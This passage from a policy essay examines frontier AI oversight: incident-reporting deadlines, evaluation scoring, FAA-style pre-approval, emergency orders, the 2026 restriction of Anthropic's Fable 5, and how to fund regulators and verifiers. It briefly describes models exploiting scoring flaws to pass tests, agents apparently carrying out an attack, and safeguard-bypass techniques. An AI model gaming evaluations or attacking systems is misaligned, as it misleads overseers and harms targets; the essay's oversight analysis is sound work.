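Incident reporting would have been faster, but the FRONTIER Act's 72-hour deadline would start only once the developer learns enough to reasonably believe that a critical safety incident has occurred. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on July 16, and OpenAI concluded on July 20 that its agents had probably carried it out. If the 72 hours ran from that conclusion, the report would have been due on July 23, ten days after the attack ended. A developer with poor monitoring would have even longer, since it might never learn enough for the deadline to start.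 The yearly review should therefore test whether the company can detect an incident, for example by staging a harmless one.

### How much one measurement can vary

An evaluation's result can depend on how the model's attempts are scored, as in Larkfield's dispute over partial answers. METR measures a model's "time horizon", which is the time a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. Its June 2026 estimates for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol varied with how it scored the model's attempts, and METR cautioned that they were not robust.

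The scoring method can change an evaluation's result. Suppose a model attempts 100 tasks. It completes 50 properly, fails 35, and gets credit for the other 15 only by exploiting a flaw in the scoring program. Its success rate is 65 percent if evaluators count those 15 as successes, 50 percent if they count them as failures, and 59 percent if they leave them out. If a safety framework requires extra precautions above 60 percent, only the first method would trigger them.

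None of the three scoring methods is obviously wrong. The test was not meant to measure skill at exploiting flaws in the test, but doing so may itself be a warning about how the model behaves. The office should require developers to choose a scoring method before they see the results, and to report the results under the other two as well. If the release decision depends on which method is used, the office should find the evidence insufficient.

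### Approval before training or release

All the review schedules above leave the decision to release with the developer. *Certified Safe* proposes a stronger system, based mainly on the FAA's certification of aircraft designs. It would apply to any model that a company plans to train with more than a set amount of computing, and would work in four stages:

1. **Before training**, the company describes the model, its timetable and the abilities it expects, and the regulator verifies the agreed safety and security measures. Training can't begin without authorization.
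2. **During training**, the regulator monitors progress and sets the requirements for release. The company plans experiments to show that the model meets each one.
3. **After training**, the company and the regulator carry out the plan: the experiments take place, and the regulator checks the results against the requirements.
4. **On approval**, the regulator states the conditions under which the company may deploy the model and the precautions it must maintain afterward.

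Under this system, the office would have known about Larkfield's October model before the company's staff began using it in August. Larkfield would also have had to agree in advance on how to test whether the model would help someone with a virus, so the dispute over partial answers would probably have come up before the launch.

*Certified Safe* supports its choice of model by citing the FAA's record of only two deaths in American commercial aviation from 2010 until the report appeared, with over ten million flights a year. This figure leaves out the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes because they happened in Indonesia and Ethiopia. The record also depends on pilots, maintenance and air traffic control, not just the approval of designs.

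The proposal discusses its own difficulties. A company might use a model internally without permission, and a computing threshold may be a poor way to separate dangerous models from safe ones. The harder problems are writing a complete list of requirements and designing reliable experiments for each. Aircraft regulators know fairly well what a wing must withstand, but nobody has a comparable list for a model that can write software, give advice on biology and act on its own. If the requirements left out a danger, a model could pass every experiment and still be unsafe.

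Delay is the other main objection, and how much harm it does depends on the deadline. In 1938 Congress gave the Food and Drug Administration 60 days to reject a new drug, and in 1962 it extended this to 180 days. If Larkfield applied on the day it had planned to launch, a 60-day review would take longer than the typical leading model stays in front. A 180-day review would delay the October model until April 18. The disadvantage would be smaller if every competitor had to wait too, but foreign developers might not have to.

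The law must also specify what happens if the regulator misses its deadline. An understaffed office will approve models that nobody has examined if a missed deadline counts as approval, and it will block models for reasons unrelated to safety if a missed deadline prevents release.

*Certified Safe* urgently recommends better tests, clearer conditions for release and better ways to track computing. These recommendations are a good argument for preparing an approval system but a weaker one for starting it now. A legislature could begin with the early stages, requiring notice before training and measurements of ability at fixed points along the way, but not an official's permission for release.

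### Referrals, fines and the EU's powers

If Larkfield ignored a finding of deficiency, an office without enforcement powers would refer the case to an attorney general. The referral should include dated logs, interview notes and a record of what the company was told and when, since prosecutors may have to prove what its executives knew. The FRONTIER Act would prohibit a developer from knowingly making an inaccurate statement in its report on a new model, but a reasonable statement made in good faith would not break the law.

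The bill would allow a fine of up to $1 million per violation and treat each day as a separate violation. If Larkfield published no safety framework for 40 days after the deadline, it could owe $40 million, about 1.3 percent of its yearly revenue. State attorneys general who had opted in could also sue, but a federal lawsuit over the same violations would pause theirs. The state case could resume only if a court dismissed the federal one without a binding resolution, so a lenient federal settlement might end a stronger state case.

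European regulators can do more on their own. Schuett and colleagues note that the EU's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk to evaluate them, reduce those risks and report serious incidents. Since August 2, 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce these duties. It can demand documents and, if they are not enough, test the model or appoint independent experts to test it. It can then require the provider to reduce a risk, restrict the model or withdraw it from the European market.

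The Commission can fine a provider up to 3 percent of its worldwide yearly revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. For Larkfield, the limit would be $90 million. The Commission can also fine a provider for refusing access to a model, so a provider can't avoid a bad result by keeping the testers out. The EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine. The power to test matters more than the size of the fine, because it lets the Commission check a doubtful claim without waiting for a provider to cooperate or a prosecutor to take an interest.

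### Emergency orders under the FRONTIER Act

Fines are too slow to stop a model that is about to cause a disaster. The FRONTIER Act's emergency power would cover a model's development and internal use as well as its release. A licensed private verifier that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have 72 hours to refer it to the Secretary of Commerce, according to Rep. Trahan's office.

The Secretary could begin with a provisional order, but would first give the developer notice and a chance to fix the problem, unless the danger left no time. If Larkfield received such an order on November 1, it would have until November 11 to request a hearing. If it made the request that day, the Secretary would have until December 11 to decide, and the order would lapse on December 16. Before then, the Secretary could replace it with a final order lasting 90 days, until mid-March. Any renewal would require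 a new finding based on the facts at that time.

The Secretary would have to show Larkfield the evidence and justify the order at the hearing. But the Secretary would also choose the hearing officer, and courts could hear only constitutional claims until the order became final. Larkfield could therefore lose 45 days of business before an independent judge looked at the evidence. Letting the company go to court after two weeks would be fairer, and the order could remain in force in the meantime.

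Other safeguards are better. The Secretary would have to send each order to Congress within three days, publish final orders with any necessary redactions, and lift an order once the danger had passed. A developer could ask for an order to be lifted and would receive an answer within 14 days. Violations could cost $10 million a day, and anyone who willfully broke an order could go to prison for up to ten years.

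### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

The government had no such procedure in June 2026, when it restricted Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which the company had released on June 9. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the two share an underlying model, but Fable 5 had strong safeguards for public use, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went only to selected partners for defensive cybersecurity.

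Commerce Secretary Lutnick's letter reached Anthropic on June 12. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that the letter required a license before any foreign person, including Anthropic's foreign employees in the United States, could use either model. Americans could still use the models under the letter, but Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone.

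Lutnick used an "is-informed" letter, a private notice that a company needs an export license. Commerce has often sent such letters to restrict sales of semiconductors to China, but Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* calls the breadth of this one unprecedented. It cited two authorities:

- a 2018 law that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security;
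- a regulation that lets Commerce require licenses where an item might reach military-intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia.

Neither fits easily. The regulation concerns particular countries, but the letter covered foreigners from every country. Mayer Brown also points to three opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, in which Commerce did not treat remote use of cloud software as an export. Congress is considering a bill to give Commerce power over remote access, which suggests the department may not have had it already.

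Commerce's best argument is probably that access might give away some of the technology, because a foreign laboratory could put huge numbers of questions to a model and use the answers to train its own. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* counters that under export rules, giving a foreign national in the United States a program in machine-readable form isn't an export, even though an expert might reconstruct the source code from it. On June 23, a customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order.

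The evidence was disputed too. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* complained that the letter gave no details of the security concern and that officials described the evidence only verbally. Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* reports that an unnamed senior official blamed the company's "recklessness" in responding to problems with the release. Anthropic later tested several weaker models and found that they could identify the same software flaws. If that is right, restricting Fable 5 alone did little for security, but Anthropic stood to benefit from that result. An office with its own testers could have made the same comparison before the government acted.

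According to S&P Global (2026), Jeffrey Kessler, who heads Commerce's export-control bureau, told a House committee that there had been no interagency review of Lutnick's reasoning and that none was required.

On June 26, Lutnick let approved organizations and their foreign employees use Mythos 5 but kept the restrictions on Fable 5, as Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports. He lifted the remaining controls on June 30. In return, Anthropic agreed to look for security risks, cooperate on protocols for current and future models, and report malicious activity. Commerce can reimpose the restrictions if the company breaks these commitments or circumstances change, according to DW, the German broadcaster.

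Anthropic had by then trained a new filter that it said blocked the reported technique more than 99 percent of the time, though the filter also refused more harmless requests. It applies to both Americans and foreigners. Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026) found it unclear what the company had done about access by foreign nationals, the stated subject of the order. The government's real concern seems to have been the safeguards, and it used export law because it had no procedure for judging them.

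There was also no agreed way to decide how serious a weakness in the safeguards had to be before it required action. Anthropic has since begun drafting a scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. It would score a technique for getting around safeguards on how much ability it unlocks, how many kinds of attack it helps, how easily someone could turn it into an attack and how hard it is to find. These criteria are sensible, but the companies would be grading weaknesses in their own products, so a government office should set the level that triggers action.

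Under the FRONTIER Act, Lutnick would have had to determine that Fable 5 posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The company would normally have received notice and a chance to fix the problem, and could have seen the evidence at a hearing. Even so, a provisional order could have lasted longer than these controls, which lasted 18 days.

The bill would also make its emergency procedure the only way for federal officials, including the president, to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. But Commerce based its June letter on the danger that foreign military-intelligence services would obtain the models, so it could argue that this was a different ground and resend the letter. To prevent that, Congress would have to extend the clause to any federal order that restricts a frontier model for safety or security reasons.

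## Who should pay for oversight

An office that repeats developers' tests and defends its orders in court needs money every year, and so do any private verifiers it licenses. The sums are small by the industry's standards. The 20 examiners in the earlier example would cost $10 million a year, or $2 million per developer if five share the bill. The amount matters much less than who could withdraw the money after an unwelcome finding.

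The money for oversight can come from taxes, from a filing fee that a developer pays with each certification, or from a levy, a recurring charge that divides the regulator's costs among the companies it oversees. A developer can also pay an examiner it chooses. Or all the companies can pay into a pooled fund, and a third party can select the examiners and pay them from it.

| Source | Who can cut the money | Who can threaten to withhold it | Likely effect on findings |
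|---|---|---|---|
| General taxation | The legislature, or the executive through staffing | Politicians, sometimes after lobbying | Caution about findings that embarrass the government |
| Filing fee | The legislature; developers that file less | A developer that postpones releases | A financial reason to welcome releases |
| Levy | Whoever approves the budget | Companies that lobby together | Pressure on the whole program more than on one finding |
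| Direct payment | The developer | The developer, whenever a contract ends | Leniency, to win repeat business |
| Pooled fund | Whoever approves the fund's budget | A large payer, if there are few | More candid examiners, but pressure on the fund's managers |

### Taxes and filing fees

An office funded by taxes does not rely on companies for money, but its funding depends on the yearly budget. The U.S. Food and Drug Administration (FDA) receives both tax money and industry fees. Between the 2021 and 2026 fiscal years, its tax funding rose by 4 percent, far less than prices did, while its fee income rose by 32 percent, based on figures in the Congressional Research Service's *The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) Budget* (2026). Legislators find it easier to approve spending that companies pay for. However, charging fees does not always remove the need for a yearly vote. California's proposed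 Frontier Model Division, for example, would have needed such a vote to spend its own fees.

A less obvious flaw of a filing fee is that the office would lose income when it persuaded developers not to release dangerous models. If the $10 million office relied entirely on fees from 24 new models a year, it would charge about $417,000 for each. Persuading one developer to shelve four dangerous models would then lose it $1.7 million, enough to pay three of its examiners.

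The FDA largely avoids this problem. By law it aims to raise only a fifth of its prescription drug fees from new applications and the rest from yearly charges on approved products, according to the FDA's *Financial Report to Congress Prescription Drug User Fee Amendments FY 2025*. Application income fell short of its target in 2024 and recovered the following year. An AI office with only a few developers would face much larger swings in application income.

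### What the drug industry's fees changed

By the early 1990s, patients and drug companies were complaining that the FDA took too long to approve medicines. The agency was supposed to decide within 180 days but faced no real penalty for taking longer. In the Prescription Drug User Fee Act of 1992, Congress let the agency charge drug companies fees and hire more reviewers with the money. In return, the FDA accepted deadlines, which it renegotiates with the industry every five years.

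The average review time did fall, from 33 months in 1991 to 19 months in 2001, as KFF Health News' *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress* reported in 2008. By then the FDA was promising to decide on 90 percent of new drugs within ten months, or six months for priority drugs. The FDA isn't legally required to meet these targets, but it has to seek renewal of its fees every five years.

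Fees now supply just over half of the FDA's budget. In drug review, their share was 77 percent in 2025, when the agency spent $1.36 billion from fees and $399 million from taxes. The FDA pools the fees, so a company does not pay the people who review its drug and can't punish them by refusing to pay.

The industry's influence comes instead through the renewal talks. The current law expires on September 30, 2027, and without a new one the FDA could no longer collect the fees, according to BIO (2026), a biotechnology trade association. When the latest talks opened, FDA Commissioner Marty Makary said he would like lower fees, RAPS, a society for regulatory professionals, reported. Industry negotiators have since questioned the agency's increased spending. Such talks are a legitimate way to control costs, but they also let companies bargain regularly with their regulator over how quickly it must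 judge their products.

Tobacco regulation shows that an industry can pay the whole cost of its oversight without getting regular chances to bargain over the fees. Tobacco fees fund the FDA's entire tobacco program, and the law authorizing them has no expiry date. But the program's income has hardly grown, from $682 million in 2021 to $688 million in 2026. A permanent levy that rose automatically with inflation would avoid both the bargaining and the stagnant income.

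Congress also tried to stop fees from replacing taxes. The FDA may collect drug fees only if its tax funding, and its spending of tax money on drug review, stay above their inflation-adjusted 1997 levels. In 2025 the minimum for tax funding was $1.59 billion and the actual appropriation was $3.52 billion, so Congress could have cut the appropriation by more than half without breaching the minimum. Spending minimums can also take money from other work. FDA employees feared in 2025 that a proposed budget would force them to cut programs without fee income to meet the minimums elsewhere, according to the Pink Sheet's *US FDA Could Miss User Fee Spending Triggers*.

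Fees did not protect the FDA's staff from cuts. The Trump administration eliminated 3,500 FDA positions in 2025, nearly a fifth of the workforce, according to ITIF's *Preserving PDUFA Is Critical for US Biopharmaceutical Innovation* (2025). That year the agency's unspent drug fees grew by $117 million, and its main drug center filled only one of four new reviewer posts meant to handle a growing workload. An AI office could likewise have enough money but too few staff to review filings, so a law that protects its income should also protect its authority to hire.

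### Do deadlines lead to worse decisions?

In March 2008, Daniel Carpenter, a political scientist at Harvard, and two co-authors reported in the *New England Journal of Medicine* that drugs the FDA approved just before a deadline were more likely to have safety problems later. They counted a drug as having a problem if it left the market or received a "black box" warning, the FDA's most serious kind. They initially found such problems in 14 percent of the drugs approved near a deadline and 3 percent of the others.

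The FDA replied that it could not reproduce the numbers. One of its officials also said the agency approves the vast majority of new drugs at or just before the deadline, as Fierce Pharma's *On-deadline drug data disputed* reported. But in Carpenter's data only 28 percent of approvals fell near a deadline, so the two sides were probably counting differently.

Carpenter admitted that his team had missed four or five warnings, but said the FDA's records had gaps too. His corrected figures were 15 percent of 88 drugs against 5 percent of 226 others, according to KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines*. That is about 13 drugs in the first group, compared with about four at the lower rate. Because the difference is only roughly nine drugs, a few disputed records noticeably affect the result.

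*The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion* (Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues, 2012) revisited the question over a longer period and with more measures of harm. It again found that approvals piled up before deadlines and that the drugs approved then had more problems. It gives a persuasive explanation, which is that everyone can see at once when an agency misses a deadline, and legislators can respond by cutting its budget, while the harm from a poor decision is uncertain and may take years to appear. The paper also suggests that deadlines do the most damage to the final stage of review, when officials should be settling a drug's warnings and plans for managing its risks.

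But Schick, Lanthier and Nardinelli, in *Time Enough for Safety*, found errors in the 2012 data and argued that the analysis had left out obvious alternative explanations. After they corrected for these, the link was neither robust nor statistically significant. Their criticism may still be right even though Nardinelli, as an FDA economist, had a reason to defend the agency.

The evidence that drug review deadlines affect when officials decide is stronger than the evidence that they make drugs less safe. Even if the deadlines do make drugs less safe, the fees are not directly responsible, and faster approval also helped patients who would otherwise have waited. A legislature creating an AI review body can keep deadlines out of fee negotiations by writing any deadlines into law itself.

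### Levies: the audit regulator and FINRA

The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) inspects the firms that audit American public companies, but gets most of its money from those firms' customers. Under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, public companies pay a yearly "accounting support fee", and brokers have also had to contribute since 2010. An audit firm that resents a bad inspection therefore cannot retaliate by withholding the fee, and each of the thousands of payers contributes too little to matter on its own.

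The SEC approves the PCAOB's budget and fee every year, so the PCAOB can still come under political pressure. For 2026, the SEC approved a budget of about $362 million, roughly 9 percent less than in 2025, and cut board members' pay. In May 2025, the House of Representatives had passed a budget bill that would have abolished the PCAOB and given its work to the SEC. The provision failed only because the Senate's parliamentarian ruled that it did not belong in a budget bill.

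Secure funding did not protect the PCAOB from capture through the prospect of better-paid jobs. Between 2015 and 2017, the audit firm KPMG recruited PCAOB employees, then used them and a former colleague who still worked at the regulator to obtain secret lists of the audits that inspectors planned to check. AI examiners will receive similar offers, so a new body needs rules on staff moving to AI developers as well as secure funding.

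Hassabis modeled his proposed AI standards body on FINRA, which regulates brokers and charges its member firms according to their revenue, staff and trading. FINRA's board approves the budget, and the SEC reviews fee changes and can suspend them. In late 2024 FINRA filed fee increases to take effect between 2025 and 2029, so it could plan several years ahead without asking Congress for money.

Hassabis recommends that industry pay for the AI body's staff and computing (Claims Journal, 2026). The Washington Examiner opinion article *Trump’s FINRA for AI sounds odd* argues that members' payments could fund evaluators and equipment without yearly appropriations. This is an advantage, particularly for hiring. But FINRA collects from more than 3,000 firms, and few of them could damage it by leaving. If five AI developers funded the AI body, they could easily meet and agree that its budget was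 too high.

### When a company pays its own examiner

The FRONTIER Act would have developers hire their own auditors and verifiers. Companies get credit ratings, which tell investors how likely a borrower is to repay, in a similar way. Investors paid for these ratings until the early 1970s, when the agencies began charging the companies and banks whose bonds they rated.

That change created a natural experiment, because Moody's began charging issuers in 1970 and Standard & Poor's did so only in 1974. John Jiang, Mary Harris Stanford and Yuan Xie (2012), in *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?*, compared the two agencies' ratings of the same bonds. While only Moody's charged issuers, its ratings were higher on average. After Standard & Poor's also began charging them, its ratings rose and the difference disappeared. This is better evidence about the effect of charging issuers than the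 2008 financial crisis, when many other things also went wrong.

The 2008 financial crisis shows how much damage lenient credit ratings can do. Banks bundled risky mortgages into securities and needed the top rating, AAA, to sell them widely. They paid credit rating agencies to rate the securities, and if one agency refused to give a AAA rating, a bank could go to another, as Kalkar and colleagues explain. Moody's later downgraded 83 percent of the mortgage securities it had rated AAA in 2006, according to the commission that Congress set up to investigate the crisis. Payment by the banks was not the only cause, because the agencies had also badly underestimated how far house prices could fall across the country. But an agency that might lose a client to a more optimistic rival had little reason to look for flaws in its own models.

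Shopping for a favorable result does harm even when every verifier is honest. Suppose Larkfield, the company in the earlier example, can consult three verifiers and use only the most favorable report. If each verifier independently has a 20 percent chance of missing a serious flaw in Larkfield's model, there is a 49 percent chance that at least one will miss it. The FRONTIER Act would make this harder by requiring verifiers to send their reports to officials and the developer at the same time. Verifiers would still know that Larkfield could replace a strict one when the contract ended.

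British financial regulators can limit this influence while still making the firm pay. Under section 166 of the Financial Services and Markets Act 2000, the Financial Conduct Authority can order a review of a firm by a "skilled person", such as an accountant or a lawyer. The regulator decides what the review will cover. It either appoints the reviewer itself or lets the firm do so, subject to the regulator's approval, and the firm pays in both cases.

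An AI office could use this power when it doubted Larkfield's claim about the virus tests but had no biologist of its own. The power would be most useful for problems that nobody could have budgeted for. Kalkar and colleagues point out that the law would have to define when an office may order such a review. The law should also let the office appoint the reviewer whenever it has reason to distrust the company.

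### The trial in Gujarat

The best evidence on different ways of paying examiners comes from Gujarat, in western India. The state required factories with a high potential for pollution to hire an auditor each year, and the factories chose and paid these auditors themselves. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan (2013) tested an alternative in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*.

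Their two-year experiment covered 473 plants. They randomly selected 233 for a new system and left the rest under the old one. The new system differed in four ways:

- the researchers assigned auditors to plants at random;
- auditors received a fixed fee from a central pool, not from the plant;
- independent engineers repeated a random sample of the auditors' measurements;
- in the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

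Under the old system, auditors reported that only 7 percent of plants exceeded the limit for particles in the air. The researchers' own measurements showed that 59 percent did. Many of the false readings fell just below the legal limit, a pattern that poor equipment doesn't easily explain.

Auditors under the new system were 80 percent less likely to report falsely that a plant had met a standard. Some auditors worked under both systems and reported more honestly under the new one, so the improvement did not depend on finding more honest people. The plants also reduced their pollution by about 0.2 standard deviations on average. Most of the reduction came from the dirtiest plants, which faced the greatest risk of action by the state's pollution regulator once it received accurate reports.

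The trial can't show how much of the effect came from the pooled payment, because it introduced the other changes at the same time. The repeat measurements may have mattered just as much. A legislature that copied only the fund might get a much smaller improvement.

An AI model's safety is also harder to check than a chimney's emissions. A second engineer can measure the same smoke and get nearly the same number, but two competent teams can disagree about whether a model's half-useful advice on a virus counts as dangerous. Repeat tests would catch a verifier that invented results or skipped work, but would help less against one that always gave the developer the benefit of the doubt. The basic finding should still carry over, because it concerns how people treat a client who can dismiss them.

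### A pooled fund for AI verifiers

Kalkar and colleagues propose such a fund for IVOs. The law would require companies to pay in advance. A separate fund administrator would collect the money, choose a verifier for each job and pay that verifier. Neither the companies nor the verifiers would help run the fund. A public body would approve the fund's budget and fees, as the SEC does for the PCAOB, and an outside auditor would check its accounts every year.

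For each assessment, qualified verifiers would submit a plan and a price. An independent committee would oversee the choice, considering skill, security and staffing before cost. The administrator would pay in stages as the verifier completed the work, and would not need to see the findings to do so. A verifier could not earn more for a favorable result or for finding more faults.

Part of the fund would go into a protected reserve for repeat tests and incidents. If a Larkfield engineer mentioned 300 unreported attempts by a contractor, the reserve could fund an investigation, and neither Larkfield nor the original verifier could veto it. If Larkfield paid its verifier directly, the verifier would have to ask Larkfield for more money to look for evidence against it.

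These are good rules for a market with many companies. With only a handful, their first weakness is the size of each payment. Suppose five developers pay a total of $60 million a year and the largest pays 40 percent, or $24 million. If it stopped paying and challenged the law in court, a $30 million reserve would cover the gap for 15 months, and the case might take longer. If it left the market and costs stayed the same, the other four would have to pay 67 percent more and would probably lobby for a smaller fund.

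The law could require companies to pay disputed fees first and claim a refund if they win in court. New York's ban on operating a frontier model without paying is already a strong sanction. The government could also lend the fund money to cover a missing payment. Kalkar and colleagues call for enforcement and sufficient reserves, but with so few companies paying, the reserve should cover at least a year of the largest company's contribution.

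Meta's Oversight Board, which reviews the company's decisions about removing content from its platforms, shows that advance payment gives a reviewer only partial independence from a single payer. Meta put $130 million into an irrevocable trust to fund the board for six years. It can't take that money back if the board rules against it, but the board depends on Meta to top up the trust, so its independence weakens as the money runs out. An AI fund should therefore collect each contribution well before the previous one is spent.

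Kalkar and colleagues would let qualified verifiers take turns under a transparent rotation or compete for each job. If only four verifiers worked in a fixed order, Larkfield could schedule its riskiest model for the one it considered weakest, so the administrator should draw the verifier's name at random after Larkfield announces its release date. Companies could reasonably object to a verifier over a conflict of interest or a lack of qualifications, but three successful objections would leave Larkfield with the fourth. Someone outside the company should decide each objection and publish the reasons.

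Adding more payers would reduce each developer's share of the funding, but it would not fix the shortage of verifiers. Kalkar and colleagues want businesses that use AI to contribute as the market grows, much as audited companies pay for the PCAOB. If 1,000 business customers paid $30,000 each, they would cover half of the $60 million, and the largest developer's share of the fund would fall from 40 percent to 20 percent. Public money could also reduce developers' shares. The U.S. Environmental Protection Agency and vehicle manufacturers jointly fund the Health Effects Institute, which studies air pollution, and separate committees review its research without the sponsors' involvement.

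Even with these changes, five companies could press politicians to shrink the fund or appoint a timid administrator. The proposal makes this somewhat easier by placing the administrator inside the body that licenses the verifiers, although with its own governing board. A government that controlled both could decide who was qualified and who got the work. It would be safer to keep the administrator entirely separate from the licensing body and give the fund permanent authority to collect its money, so that the companies would have to persuade a legislature to change the law.

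A pooled fund would still be much better than letting developers choose and pay their examiners, because a company that can now get rid of an examiner by not renewing a contract would instead have to win a public political fight. The government would still need its own staff, and a permanent levy is a better way to fund them. Taxes should cover the start-up costs, before there is anyone to charge, and the work of deciding what counts as safe.

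A developer could also pay its bills and still withhold access to its models. The Council on Foreign Relations recommends that any agreement with developers combine several years of funding with access to their models, including those they use only internally, so that a company can't quietly withdraw either one. A statute could go further and set the same penalty for refusing access as for refusing to pay.

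## Calculating and collecting the fee

A levy begins with an estimate of what the office will cost, and California has already produced several for AI work.

### What an AI office costs

In 2025 California's Department of Justice expected to need $7 million a year for 28 posts under SB 69, a bill to build up its AI expertise, according to the Assembly Committee on Appropriations' *SB 69* (2025). It expected to need $2 million a year for eight posts under a draft of SB 53 that would have had it receive incident reports as well as enforce the law, according to the committee's *SB 53* (2025). Both estimates come to $250,000 a post, including outside consultants, so an office of 40 would cost $10 million a year.

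The SB 53 posts were for attorneys, analysts, IT specialists and legal secretaries, who cost less than people able to test a frontier model. The examiners in the earlier examples cost $500,000 each, and the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Fee Schedules; Fee Recovery for Fiscal Year 2026* (2026) suggests that this is realistic. The NRC budgets about $228,000 for the salary and benefits of each employee who works directly on regulation, and almost $499,000 once managers, support staff and other overheads are included. The same $10 million could therefore pay for 40 posts of the kind California priced, or for about 20 examiners and their overheads.

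A regulator's costs can go well beyond salaries. The European Commission's *Report from the Commission to the European Parliament and the Council* (2026) puts the fee-funded cost of supervising large online platforms in 2025 at €42.56 million, with about 138 full-time staff. Half of the money went on staff, and most of the rest paid for outside expertise, IT services and software. An AI office that repeats developers' tests would also need expensive computing, so a budget based on headcount alone would probably be too low.

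The California Legislative Analyst's Office expected the state's proposed AI safety commission to cost tens of millions of dollars a year, many times the estimate for SB 53. The gap is mostly due to the commission's much broader powers, since the eight people under the SB 53 draft would mainly have handled reports and enforcement. A legislature should therefore settle the body's duties before it sets the fee.

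### When a fee becomes a tax

In California, a bill that raises a tax needs a two-thirds vote in each house of the Legislature. Under Proposition 26, which voters approved in 2010, any charge the state imposes is a tax unless it fits one of a few exceptions. The exception most useful to an AI office covers fees for the reasonable regulatory costs of issuing licenses and carrying out investigations, inspections and audits.

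If a company sues, the state must prove that the charge is no higher than necessary to cover those costs. It must also prove that the company's share bears a fair or reasonable relationship to the burden it places on the regulator, or to the benefit it receives. An office could fail the second test even with a modest total budget.

This explains the wording of the fee provision in SB 1047. The California Legislature classed the July 2024 draft as a bill that could pass by simple majority, so its certification fee could not be a tax. In July, the wording changed from a fee that covered reasonable costs to one that could not exceed them, which set the maximum that Proposition 26 requires. A developer might still have challenged part of the fee, because it would have helped fund an open-source committee that advised legislators on tax credits, and that work is hard to describe as inspecting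 or auditing the companies that paid. A safer statute would list the tasks that the fee may fund and pay for everything else from taxes.

The proposed ballot measure would be easier to enact because California voters can approve a statewide tax by simple majority. Its yearly assessments could reach 0.5 percent of a company's revenue from California, or $10 million for a company earning $2 billion there. Initial registration fees would also rise with California revenue.

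Federal agencies face a different limit, since only Congress can impose taxes. A 1952 law, the Independent Offices Appropriation Act, lets agencies charge identifiable recipients for services. The Supreme Court read that law narrowly in two 1974 cases. In *National Cable Television Association v. United States*, it held that the Federal Communications Commission had to base its charges on the value of the service to the recipient. In *Federal Power Commission v. New England Power*, it rejected yearly charges that the power commission had spread across whole industries, including companies that had received no particular service.

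An AI levy split among developers by revenue would look much like the power commission's charge, so a federal agency could not safely impose one under the 1952 law alone. Congress can authorize such a levy directly. In 1989 the court upheld safety fees that Congress had approved for pipeline companies, regardless of whether the fees counted as taxes. The FRONTIER Act's registration fee would not amount to such a levy, so the new Under Secretary would probably need further authority from Congress to charge developers for supervising private verifiers.

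### Hourly charges plus an annual fee

Congress has given the NRC both kinds of power. A company pays by the hour when the agency reviews its application or inspects its plant, and licensees share most of the remaining costs through annual fees. In fiscal year 2026 the agency must recover $818.8 million, and it expects $188.2 million of that from charges for particular services and $630.6 million from annual fees. The standard hourly rate is $337, and each of the 95 operating power reactors owes an annual fee of $5.554 million, whatever its size.

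In the earlier example, six specialists took six weeks to examine a model. At 40 hours a week each and the NRC's rate, the developer would owe about $485,000. Under hourly billing, a company that keeps clear logs pays less because the reviewers finish sooner. But hourly billing also gives the company a reason to resent every extra question, and it gives the office a reason to ask unnecessary ones.

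The NRC's hourly rate recently rose from $318 to $337 even though the budget behind it fell by 3.3 percent. The agency had lost about 121 direct staff, mainly through voluntary resignations, so it had to spread its overheads over fewer billable hours. Faster reviews of license renewals also reduced the hours the agency expected to bill to reactor owners. This benefited the companies renewing their licenses but left more for the annual fee to cover.

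The NRC is introducing fixed caps on some service fees, under an executive order that President Trump signed in May 2025. A cap makes a bill predictable, but if an AI office had one, the law would need to specify who pays for the extra work when a difficult model takes longer than expected to review. Otherwise reviewers would have a reason to stop once the fee reached the cap.

An AI office could reasonably charge by the hour for unusual work, such as investigating one company's missing test results. I would not make hourly charges its main source of income because, like filing fees, they would bring in less money in a quiet year, when the office would still have to keep its specialists.

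### New York's pro rata levy

New York's AI office will charge only large frontier developers. Section 1428 of the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* requires the Department of Financial Services to assess them "in pro rata shares" for the cost of running the scheme.

The act does not define the shares. The department could divide the cost equally, or by revenue, number of models or some measure of business in New York. If five developers split $10 million equally, each would pay $2 million, but if they split it by revenue, a developer with 3 percent of their combined revenue would pay only $300,000. The office can choose the method by regulation, without new legislation.

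The fee has a precedent in the New York Department of Financial Services' 2023 rule for businesses licensed to deal in virtual currency. CryptoSlate's *New York NYDFS Virtual Currency Assessment Regulation* describes a yearly bill with two parts. One covers the baseline cost of an examination. The other depends on how much virtual currency the company holds for customers and how many New York transactions it handled in the previous year, with companies sorted into small, medium and large categories.

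Fee categories for AI developers might use the number of frontier models and New York revenue. Categories are easy to administer, but a company just over a boundary can pay much more than one just under it. There are so few developers that the department could instead calculate a percentage for each.

The two laws also differ in what the department may recover. It can charge virtual currency businesses only for expenses "solely attributable" to regulating them, whereas the RAISE Act lets it recover "all direct and indirect costs" from AI developers. Developers may therefore have to pay for some of the department's rent, computer systems and senior management. The department should publish how it calculates that part of the bill, because a company can't otherwise tell whether it is paying for AI oversight or bank supervision.

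The virtual-currency rule also differs from the RAISE Act in allowing a special assessment when an investigation concerns only one company. The RAISE Act mentions only pro rata shares, so a developer might argue that the department can't charge it the full cost of an investigation into its own conduct. Without special assessments, developers that weren't under investigation would have to help pay for it.

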